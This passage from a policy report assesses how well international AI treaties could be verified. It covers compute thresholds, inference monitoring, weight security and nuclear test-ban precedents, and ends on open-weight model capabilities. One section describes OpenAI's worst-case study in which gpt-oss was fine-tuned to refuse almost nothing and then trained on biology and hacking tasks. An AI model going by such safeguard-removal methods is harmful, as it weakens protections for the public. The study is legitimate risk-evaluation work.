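Size is again the main difficulty. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think governments could eventually verify rules on both training and use, once engineers have built and tested the missing technology, but they limit this claim to activity that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months. Their paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, sets out six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical: security features inside the chips that record what they do, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities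 such as power use. The other three rely on people: protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. Satellite images are only a supplement, because a determined government could get around them.

Measurement error can hide small violations, because inspectors would check samples of the declared work and estimate the rest. Even if they could account for the activity of a 100,000-chip data centre to within 1 per cent, the unexplained 1 per cent would equal the output of 1,000 chips. That is enough to run an existing model for a great many people, or to reach the threshold of the MIRI training ban in 12 days. The problem grows with the world's supply of chips, because the same amount of computation becomes a smaller fraction of the total.

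Consumer hardware also makes small-scale use hard to verify. Baker and colleagues calculate that 100 high-end gaming cards have the same computing power as 33 H100s, so about 50 cards would exceed the 16-chip limit. To verify how people use tens of AI chips, inspectors would therefore also have to check that nobody was secretly assembling gaming cards. Fifty gaming cards are harder to combine into one efficient machine than two AI servers, but shops sell them to anyone, and few governments would want to register every buyer. Baker and colleagues consider it partly an advantage that their methods don't go this far, because that limits government overreach.

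Small-scale use also involves few people. Published contributor lists name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini, and probably leave out many of those who built and maintained the data centres. Any of these people might report a violation. Somebody who runs a finished model on a few chips may have no colleagues who could blow the whistle or be interviewed.

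Inspectors can still check the largest uses, which need data centres that they can find and enter. But Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear whether a frontier model is dangerous only when used on a large scale. If a few copies are enough to be dangerous, six layers of verification for thousands of chips will not detect them.

### What changes when the weights are public

According to Scher and Thiergart, monitoring inference requires knowing about every copy of the model. This is conceivable for an unpublished model, because the developer could keep the weights in the data centre where it trained them, or in a few others, and inspectors could watch those sites. Encryption could add protection if only approved chips could decrypt the weights. Inspectors could then require automatic filters that check requests and answers for forbidden content, without reading every conversation themselves.

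If the weights are secured this way, inspectors might be able to check even small uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that chip security features and network devices could show that a model remains contained and that its owner has declared everything done with it. The other four layers probably would not work at that scale, for the measurement and staffing reasons already given.

Model weights would need exceptional security. Guards and passwords at most companies protect a model from outsiders, but here they would also have to stop the developer's own staff and the data centre's host government, since either might want a secret copy. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that it would take one to five years to secure weights inside their data centre. They said strong security for weights might be the only way to monitor inference at all.

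Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the file can use it without a key, and nobody can list or recall the copies. If inspectors missed a single copy, it would be enough to replace all those they deleted.

Inspectors could try to watch the machines instead of the copies of a model, but they would have to watch every machine able to run it, including the one or two servers that the MIRI draft exempts and, for smaller models, laptops. Scher and Thiergart thought controlling all the hardware would be very difficult even for a model that needs more than 64 leading chips, and probably infeasible for one that runs on consumer machines. Restricting most of the world's chips might raise confidence, but the remaining chips could still run the model.

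Better technology for supervising inference does not let inspectors verify small-scale use of open models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models. Commercial providers already used the basic technology for fifteen of them. None was adequate against a capable government that runs the models itself. The ratings apply to models that companies serve from their own machines. Ansari treats open-weight models and consumer hardware as a gap in coverage, because there is no provider to keep records or refuse requests. Where there is a provider, checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

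A treaty can set rules for the use of unpublished models if their owners secure them in time. Once a model is published, a treaty can cover at most the large data centres that serve it to many people.

### The distance between the treaty lines and reliable detection

Satellite detection becomes fairly dependable at 10,000 H100-equivalents, about 600 times MIRI's 16-chip limit. The looser treaties start licensing at about 100 or 1,000 H100s, which is closer to that scale but still below it.

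How much an undetected cluster matters depends on what it could do. The next table extends the MIRI draft's calculation for 16 chips to larger clusters.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 117 days | 3 years | 320 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 117 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 117 days |

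A cluster of 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could break the MIRI ban in less than two weeks. If the ban were set at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same cluster would be too small to break it in a practical amount of time, and even 10,000 chips would need three years. A hidden site with 100,000 chips could exceed any of these caps within four months, but it would be the hardest to hide.

Under the two-year standard behind the 16-chip limit, inspectors who can reliably find only clusters of 10,000 H100s or more could verify a ban on training runs above about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 600 times the MIRI limit. If a government could hide 100,000 chips, that threshold would rise to 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

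Governments that think 10²⁶ FLOP is already too dangerous cannot accept a ban that starts that high. They would have to rely on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies to detect anything that uses fewer than 10,000 chips, and nobody outside those agencies knows how well that would work. Their best protection is to track new chips from the start, which keeps the hidden stock from growing. Tracking new chips would not account for those sold before the treaty, and manufacturers sell more of these every month that negotiations continue.

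## Nuclear treaties that banned only the tests they could detect

In the 1950s, diplomats who wanted to end nuclear testing had much the same problem as the drafters of a training cap. They could detect only some kinds of test from abroad, and their governments could not agree on inspections for the rest. The four treaties that eventually resulted are the main precedent for a cap, because they restrict how governments develop a technology without limiting existing stockpiles.

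| Treaty | Signed | In force | Banned | Still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | October 1963 | Explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | Underground explosions of any size, if no debris crosses a border |
| Threshold Test Ban Treaty | July 1974 | December 1990 | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty | May 1976 | December 1990 | Single peaceful explosions above 150 kilotons | Smaller ones, and groups of them up to 1,500 kilotons in total |
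| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | September 1996 | Not yet | All nuclear explosions | Experiments without a self-sustaining chain reaction |

A kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb released about 15.

### Three inspections or seven

In March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll. It yielded about 15,000 kilotons, nearly double the prediction, and the fallout gave the crew of a Japanese fishing boat radiation sickness. Public alarm over such accidents pushed governments into talks, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere*. The Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, argued in 1956 that nobody could test in secret, so a ban needed no inspectors. President Eisenhower replied that the vast Soviet territory could hide all but the largest explosions.

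Scientists from both blocs met in Geneva in the summer of 1958 to study whether a test ban could be monitored. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric tests down to 1 kiloton and 90 per cent of underground tests down to 5 kilotons, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), which draws on declassified American documents. Their report was vague about who would staff the posts and decide when an inspection was necessary.

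Underground tests were harder to identify because the monitoring posts also recorded earthquakes. An explosion pushes on the surrounding rock equally in all directions, so it produces mainly compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the ground along their direction of travel. An earthquake, in which two blocks of crust slip past each other, also produces strong shear waves, which move the ground sideways. A seismologist can usually tell the two apart on a clear recording, but the signal from a small, distant event may barely rise above the vibration from wind, ocean waves and traffic, which hides the details that would identify it. In the late 1950s, new data from American underground tests suggested that the methods recommended at Geneva were unreliable below about magnitude 4.75. Burr and Montford say the new data exaggerated the difficulty, but nobody knew that during the talks.

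The Americans and British therefore wanted teams to visit the sites of unexplained events. The Americans wanted one inspection for every five events. Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, applied this rule to both sides' estimates in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). The United States would want 12 inspections if Soviet scientists were right that their country had at most 60 unexplained events a year, and 20 if there were 100. Better instruments reduced the number of unexplained events, and by February 1963 the American demand had fallen to seven. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining about "NATO spies", and later returned to two or three, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. Dean thought so few would be nearly useless, because the inspecting side would always have to keep one in reserve, and using the first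 would start an argument over whether it could use the others.

President Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five inspections. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, looked for a way to reach five without asking Khrushchev to give up his own number. About 73 per cent of Soviet earthquakes happened in the Kuril Islands and Kamchatka, two remote areas with few military secrets. In his *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner proposed accepting three inspections anywhere in the country and adding two in the Kurils only. He judged that this would deter cheating about as well as five ordinary inspections.

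The number of inspections was probably not the only obstacle. Negotiators also disagreed about how large an area a team could search and who would be on it. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". If that was his main worry, a better formula for inspections would not have helped much. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep testing regardless of what inspectors could see, and conservative senators demanded a system with no gaps.

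The American and Soviet governments had come close to a different compromise in the spring of 1960. It would have banned all tests except small underground ones, with a temporary, unverified promise not to conduct those either. Then the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit where leaders might have completed the deal collapsed. A similar promise was already in effect. The three nuclear powers had stopped testing in November 1958 without inspections, and the pause held for almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American research organisation CNA, classes the pause as a success that ended in failure.

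On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev proposed a test ban that left out underground tests. The West had made similar offers several times, and both sides believed their own instruments could detect tests in the other three environments. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished the text in ten days. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), which draws on interviews with American diplomats, puts the signing 21 days after the talks opened. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The Joint Chiefs helped its passage by dropping their opposition in return for continued underground testing and better monitoring.

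### Less fallout and more explosions

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and kept testing there, China until 1980. The benefit to public health was still large. Radiation Dosimetry's *What is Nuclear Fallout* puts the average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout at about 130 microsieverts in 1963 and about 10 in recent years. *Changes in Tritium in Radioactive Fallout over Time*, from Japan's Ministry of the Environment, reports that the dose from tritium alone peaked at 7.2 microsieverts in 1962 and was 0.01 by 1999. Part of the decline is due to radioactive decay, but continued testing on the scale of 1962 would have kept adding fallout.

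Underground tests seldom release radioactivity, as the UN's radiation committee notes in *Exposures to the public from man-made sources of radiation*. Moving the explosions underground therefore solved most of the fallout problem without reducing their number. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally* lists 2,056 tests by all countries since 1945. Its yearly figures add up to 600 tests by the end of 1963 and 1,456 afterwards, so about 70 per cent came after the first test ban. The average rose from 36 tests a year between 1951 and 1958 to 52 a year between 1964 and 1990.

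Some of Kennedy's advisers knew that a country could develop weapons entirely through underground tests, although these cost more, but thought the Limited Test Ban Treaty "was worth a try". Burr and Montford call the treaty a public health success that also made underground testing routine and so helped the superpowers develop new weapons.

### Why the next limit was 150 kilotons

In 1974 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wanted an agreement to sign at their July summit, and their negotiators produced the Threshold Test Ban Treaty in five weeks. It limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

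Detection did not determine the 150-kiloton limit. The head of the American arms control agency recommended 75 kilotons, and Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Overnight the defence secretary insisted on at least 150, and the American side raised its offer. According to van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, foreign seismic stations could readily have monitored any of the three levels. They think the government chose 150 because it interfered least with the weapons programme. Larger explosions in Nevada were already damaging buildings in Las Vegas, which limited the United States' ability to conduct them at home.

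The limit also took effect only in 1976, which left almost two years for large tests. The United States used the time to test prototypes at two to seven times the coming limit, among other devices. A laboratory director later told the Senate that the tests had supplied enough data to certify the warheads for two new missiles. In *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, Edward Ifft, who was deputy head of the American delegation, is more positive about the 150-kiloton limit. He points out that between 1972 and 1976 the Soviet Union conducted at least 24 tests above it and the United States at least 13. The limit did stop large tests that both countries had been carrying out, but only after they had done those they needed for their next weapons.

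Peaceful nuclear explosions threatened to create a loophole, because makers of a peaceful device can learn a good deal about weapons from it. The Soviet Union used such devices 124 times, to dig canals, put out oil-well fires and explore for minerals. Negotiators couldn't verify what an explosion was for, so the treaties of 1974 and 1976 count any explosion at a declared weapons test site as a weapons test and any explosion elsewhere as peaceful. Both are subject to the 150-kiloton limit, and on-site inspectors would check large groups of peaceful explosions. The MIRI draft treats intent similarly, presuming that every unauthorised run above its thresholds is aimed at superintelligence.

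### Measuring an explosion from another continent

A 150-kiloton explosion shows up on seismographs around the world, so the difficulty was to tell 150 kilotons from 200. Seismologists estimate the yield in two steps. They begin with a magnitude, *m*, taken from the first compressional waves to arrive:

*m* = log₁₀(*A*/*T*) + *C*

Here *A* is the largest height of the wave on the recording, after correction for the instrument's magnification, *T* is the time one wave takes to pass, and *C* allows for distance. Analysts average the result over many stations. They then convert the magnitude into a yield, *q*, in kilotons:

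*m* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *q* + site correction

The constants *a* and *b* come from earlier explosions of known size. The American formula relied on tests in Nevada and the Sahara, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the waves' energy. The main Soviet site in Kazakhstan lies on old, cold rock that transmits waves well, so a Soviet test looked bigger than an American one of the same size. The United States had seen the same effect in Alaska, where the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton device exploded in 1965.

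Small errors in magnitude become large errors in yield because the scale is logarithmic. Suppose *b* is 0.75 and the proper site correction is 0.4. (These are round numbers for illustration. The American values were secret.) If analysts apply a correction of only 0.2, they overestimate the yield by a factor of 10 to the power 0.2/0.75, or about 1.85, and a legal test of 150 kilotons appears to be 277 kilotons.

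Measurements also had random error. The official American figure for total uncertainty was a factor of two, which means that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Combining independent methods reduces the random error. If each of *Z* methods has an uncertainty factor *K*, the combined factor is *K* to the power 1/√*Z*, so two methods with a factor of two give 1.6, and three give 1.5. Combining methods doesn't fix a wrong site correction, which requires data from an explosion of known size at the site. The 1974 treaty provided for both countries to exchange such data after ratification, but the Senate didn't ratify it for sixteen years. In the meantime, both governments observed the limit without the data they had agreed they needed to check it.

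### The charges of Soviet cheating

American monitors began reporting Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit as soon as it took effect in 1976. The following year, the Air Force's scientific panel accepted that the yield estimates needed a site correction, but it chose one only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, to be sure of not missing a violation. This made false accusations more likely, and throughout the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

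Officials also misused the factor of two. One Pentagon witness told Congress that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might really have been 300. But a country planning to cheat could not have counted on such an error, because a 300-kiloton explosion had only about a 1 in 40 chance of measuring 150 or less. With the same error distribution, a 200-kiloton test would have about one chance in five of appearing legal, and five such tests in a row would have about 1 in 2,500. A single reading over the limit proved little, because half of all tests at exactly 150 kilotons would also measure above it, so analysts had to look at the whole series.

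*Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, examined whether Soviet tests had exceeded the 150-kiloton limit. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had central estimates above it, but the same methods also put roughly as many American tests over the limit. The office concluded that the Soviet record was consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (1987) had already attributed the accusations of Soviet violations to geology. Van der Vink and Paine's joint account is not neutral, because van der Vink directed the 1988 study and Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet test site. But Ifft, who negotiated for the US government, also reports that American experts eventually accepted lower British estimates of Soviet yields. He adds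 that nobody outside Russia yet knows whether the Soviet Union ever exceeded the limit.

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields with a different method, called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and the wave's speed gives the yield. In 1988 each country let the other try CORRTEX at its own test site, and the seismologists' methods turned out to be about as good. At the American explosion in August, CORRTEX gave 155 to 163 kilotons, apparently over the limit, while the Soviet Union's distant seismographs gave 140. Both results were within CORRTEX's claimed uncertainty, a factor of 1.3. *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, by Sykes and Ekstrom, reports that seismic waves from the Soviet explosion in September indicated 113 kilotons, very close to the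 on-site measurement.

New protocols to the two treaties required notice of every test, allowed CORRTEX measurements above 50 kilotons and inspections above 35, and gave each side access to three seismic stations in the other's country. The Senate approved both treaties unanimously in September 1990, and they entered into force on 11 December. The last Soviet test had taken place seven weeks earlier, so American inspectors never used their new rights. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States also stopped testing.

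### A full ban with a detection limit

Governments finally agreed on a complete ban in 1996. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September, and it opened for signature two weeks later, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2022) from CTBTO, the Vienna organisation that runs the monitoring network. The treaty can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, whose Senate voted it down in 1999; China, which has signed but not ratified; and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Nearly all countries behave as if it were in force. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium* records that none of the 187 signatories has openly tested since 1996, and that only North Korea has done so this century.

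Even a ban on all nuclear explosions can be reliably verified only above a certain size. The monitoring network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes (half a kiloton) or more. Smaller ones may go unidentified, especially if the tester muffles the seismic signal by exploding the device in a large underground cavity, a technique called decoupling. A full-sized cavity in hard rock or salt can reduce low-frequency waves about seventyfold. The Office of Technology Assessment considered decoupling impractical for explosions above 10 kilotons but possible for those of a few kilotons.

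That gap is now the subject of a dispute. In February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020, using decoupling to hide it, and of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tonnes. China called the charge an outright lie. The treaty organisation at first said it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion. After a second American official cited a magnitude 2.75 event recorded in Kazakhstan, the organisation confirmed two very small events on the day of the alleged test, 12 seconds apart, but said they were far below 500 tonnes and that it could not determine their cause from its data alone. *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Rusten, 2026) points out that the treaty provides for on-site inspections in such cases, but only once it enters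 into force. Rusten suggests that the nuclear powers develop voluntary neutron monitoring at their test sites in the meantime.

The 2020 dispute is harder to resolve than the one in the 1980s, when seismologists could test the accusations against hundreds of large, well-recorded explosions. Two faint signals don't give them enough data to settle the newer dispute, and neither government has much reason to accept the other's account.

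### Whether partial bans delayed a full one

The best case for partial bans is that the full ban grew out of them. The 1963 treaty states an end to all tests as its goal. The threshold treaty eventually led to the 1988 experiments, to foreign instruments on Soviet soil, and to a generation of scientists from both sides who had worked together. The Office of Technology Assessment proposed continuing this way by banning tests above 10 kilotons, which existing methods could verify, building a monitoring network designed for 1 or 2 kilotons, and lowering the limit as experience accumulated. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found the same pattern across nuclear arms control, where all the strongest verification systems followed weaker ones.

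Critics can reply that 33 years and more than 1,400 tests separated the first treaty from the last. Once fallout declined, the most visible reason for public anger was gone. In the 1980s, some officials used talks about a partial limit to avoid a complete one. CORRTEX needs a hole beside an announced explosion, so it cannot detect secret tests. A former Pentagon official wrote in 1988 that opponents of a full ban saw this as a virtue, because the more time negotiators spent on CORRTEX, the easier a full ban was to resist. White House officials told *Scientific American* much the same in private. President Carter had earlier withdrawn the threshold treaty from the Senate because he worried that opponents might attach conditions that ruled out a full ban.

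The criticism is convincing for the 1980s, because people involved admitted the tactic. It is weaker for 1963. A full ban would have required Khrushchev to admit more inspectors, the Joint Chiefs to give up testing and two-thirds of the Senate to accept some uncertainty, so the partial treaty probably did not replace an achievable full ban. Earlier treaties also did little to end testing directly. The more direct causes were two Soviet tests that leaked radioactive gas in 1989, protests in Kazakhstan that forced the main Soviet site to close, the end of the Cold War, and a pause that the US Congress imposed in 1992.

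Any party to the 1963 treaty could propose an amendment, and in 1991 a conference considered one that would have extended the ban to underground tests. Each of the three original parties had a veto, and the United States made clear that it would use its veto. The MIRI draft gives the United States and China a similar veto over the decisions of its inspectorate. If either came to prefer the existing limits, the other members would find it hard to tighten them.

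### How far the comparison with AI holds

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the argument over three inspections or seven to an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs and let each other monitor them. Daley reads both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and expects the same argument over AI. Inspectors who see enough of a data centre to confirm the size of a run may also learn how a company trains its models or how fast a country can mobilise its chips. Governments will restrict access to protect those secrets. Opponents of the agreement can then cite the remaining uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which put more secrets at risk. Better analysis software doesn't necessarily help, because it also extracts more secrets from the same data.

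Daley's account fits the nuclear record well. Khrushchev feared what inspectors would see, and American opponents of a full ban argued from uncertainty for twenty years. Daley calls the analogy "methodological, not strategic", because nuclear rivals could accept rough equality, but a country that expected to gain a lasting monopoly by winning an AI race might refuse any limit. He recommends that scientists from both countries test monitoring methods together before negotiating positions harden, as an international group of seismologists did for two decades before 1996.

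Baker, who later led the study of six verification layers, is more optimistic. The strongest nuclear verification systems have had no known major failures, and he thinks governments could reduce the problems of verifying AI training to a level that nuclear treaties have managed. They would have to develop inspection methods that protect secrets and set up an incomplete system early, with legal powers to close its gaps quickly. His conclusion covers only training on thousands of specialised chips, so it offers little evidence about the small-scale use that would go unverified.

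A high cap on training compute most closely resembles the 1963 treaty. The ban at 10²⁷ FLOP in *A Narrow Path*, for example, would start at roughly the scale where satellites and power records can be used to find the necessary data centres. The MIRI draft sets its ban a thousand times lower, well below dependable detection. It is more like the 1996 treaty, which also bans activity that its sensors cannot identify and relies on inspections and intelligence to find it. The draft's limit on post-training resembles the 1960 compromise, which combined a verified ban on large tests with little more than a promise not to conduct small ones.

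Training runs are harder to monitor from abroad than nuclear tests, because they emit nothing as distinctive as the seismic signal from an explosion, which other countries can record without permission. But they are easier to measure once inspectors are inside. Weapons designers could not predict yields exactly, so the threshold treaty had to tolerate "one or two slight, unintended breaches" a year. A developer can calculate a run's FLOP beforehand and stop when it reaches the limit.

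The partial ban reduced fallout because underground tests produced very little of it, but it did not curb the arms race because designers could learn most of what they wanted underground. Exempting small training runs from a cap would do little harm, as with fallout, if only very large runs can produce a superintelligence. If developers can build one with smaller runs and better methods, the exemption would preserve the main danger.

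A FLOP limit also becomes less restrictive as methods improve, because AI researchers routinely find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations. The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests had this problem only to a small degree. It lost some military importance as more accurate missiles needed less powerful warheads and designers got better at extrapolating from small tests, but a 150-kiloton explosion still released the same energy in 1990 as in 1974.

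The rush to test before 1976 is a more direct warning. If governments announce a cap on training runs a year or two before it applies, developers will have a strong reason to finish their largest runs first, and the MIRI draft would let the resulting models stay in use.

The parallel is weakest for small-scale activity. Eight countries are known to have tested nuclear weapons, each at a handful of sites, and a government that signed a treaty could order its own laboratories to obey. A treaty on AI would depend on governments controlling companies, universities and, for small-scale use, anyone with a suitable computer. A permitted underground test also didn't give other countries a bomb, because the government that conducted it kept the data and other countries still had to build their own weapons from scarce materials. But when a developer publishes the weights from a permitted training run,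 everyone who downloads them has the finished model.

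## How much risk remains in small-scale use of open models

The harm those downloads could do depends first on how capable the models are. In late 2026, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by several months. If a treaty took effect now, people could therefore use models close to the best of the first half of 2026 at small scale without verification.

### How far open models trail closed ones

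Epoch AI measures how far open models trail the frontier with its Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months. This test is lenient, because an open model counts as caught up if it comes out ahead in only 5 per cent of resampled versions of the data. If it must have the higher score outright, the gap is six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so 8 points is roughly seven months of progress.

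Even these figures may be too low, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests, and closed developers don't always release their best models. Test results from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) fit the first explanation. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in June, scores 91.4 per cent on a public set of graduate-level science questions, against 92.9 for Mythos Preview, a leading closed model from Anthropic. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scores 41.7 against 80.1. The gap on the science test is smaller partly because both models are near that test's ceiling.

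The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared the hacking skills of open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model four months older on 70 short tasks, and like one nearly seven months older on simulated attacks against whole networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a similar figure for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3.

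| Evaluator and date | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, best open model each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General, GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

It is less clear whether the gap is closing. AISI earlier measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests the gap has narrowed. On Epoch AI's general index, the gap has widened slightly from its average of three months between 2023 and October 2025.

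People can run most of these models under the MIRI draft's 16-chip exemption. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a trillion parameters at one byte each. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per weight and reproduced the developer's scores on two tests, so this compression reduces performance little. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models that fit on a single consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models from a year or less earlier.

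*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the gap between release dates from both the time attackers need to switch to a new model and the time before they or the defenders put it to use. Those delays could be longer or shorter than the gap, and nobody has measured them well, so the gap alone can't be used to predict when an attack will come.

### What a user can add to a downloaded model

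Benchmark scores describe a model as its developer published it. Users can improve it by giving it tools, letting it work longer or training it further, but a training cap counts only the further training. One way to compare these gains is to estimate how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Few studies report this, but it can be roughly estimated from the pace of progress. The compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, so a gain equal to six months of progress is equivalent to more than a doubling of compute, because better methods also contributed to that progress.

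More computation at inference can greatly improve a model's performance. Lyptus Research measured the length of hacking tasks that models can complete, based on the time a human would need. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex managed 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Lyptus found that this length has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. By that measure, using five times as many tokens gave the same gain as ten months of progress, or at least three times the training compute. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, but someone running an open one can also let it work longer. Ansari suggests that heavy inference might let a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP do the work of one trained with 10²⁶, though this hundredfold figure is illustrative and was not measured.

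Further training can also produce large gains without a new base model. Z.ai attributed every improvement in GLM-5.3 to post-training on the base model of GLM-5.2, as quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2 and led the open models in Epoch AI's cyber ranking in October. The MIRI draft would ban similar post-training only if it took more than 10²³ FLOP, which is about 1 per cent of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another leading open model. A limit that low would probably stop a leading company's full effort, but a small group that wanted a model to be better at one thing could more easily stay under it.

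### OpenAI's attempt at the worst case

In 2025, OpenAI needed to estimate how much a determined group could gain this way when it was deciding whether to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an adversary with expert staff, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

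They first produced a version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and answer specialist questions. They also trained it to find errors that another OpenAI model had planted in published laboratory protocols, because early tests had shown that this was its weakest skill. For hacking, they trained it on 264 competition challenges in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program.

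OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with its closed model o3, which it had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers leave out, and did worse on the other three internal tests. On four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 on average and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. It found fewer errors in protocols than human experts did. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out, however, that the best models came within five points of the experts on the tacit knowledge test.

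Wallace and colleagues did not convert these gains into training compute. On Epoch AI's general index, the unmodified gpt-oss scores about 6 points below o3, which is equivalent to five to six months of progress. If the model started equally far behind in biology, the adaptation improved it roughly as much as doubling its training compute would have. This estimate is loose because the index score for gpt-oss is uncertain and part of the improvement came from the model no longer refusing to answer.

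Training on hacking achieved much less. Scores on professional-level challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version stayed below o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures were general, such as mismanaging time or giving up on a promising approach. Extra inference did not help much either. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on an answer did not improve results, and in hacking the researchers estimated that solving three-quarters of the challenges would take 367 attempts at each. More tokens probably help most when a model can already sustain a long task, as GPT-5.3 Codex could.

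OpenAI decided it could publish gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group judged that even the fine-tuned version had not reached OpenAI's High capability threshold. On most biology tests, another open model already scored about as well as gpt-oss-120b did before fine-tuning.

The study is reassuring for a treaty in one respect. MIRI puts the cost of 10²⁴ FLOP at around a million dollars, so the imagined adversary could afford ten times the draft's limit on post-training. Someone who stayed within the exempt zone would have far less compute. But the researchers had fairly small training sets and simple tools, and most of their tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work. They also probably underestimated what the rival open models could do, because they did not fine-tune them.

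The greater weakness of this evidence is its age. Epoch AI's index gives o3 a score of 147 and gives almost 152 to Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026. The best open models can therefore no longer be considered safe on the grounds that they are weaker than o3. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) says that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all strengthened their safeguards that year because they could not rule out that new models would help someone make a biological weapon. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year, so they may well have reached that level by now, without the monitoring that closed developers added.

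Government evaluators have not repeated OpenAI's experiment on the newer models they assessed. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models. It did not check whether the answers were right, and it tested the model only with its built-in safeguards in place. AISI's comparison covered only hacking and made no special effort to draw out the models' full ability.

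### Cyberattacks with newer open models

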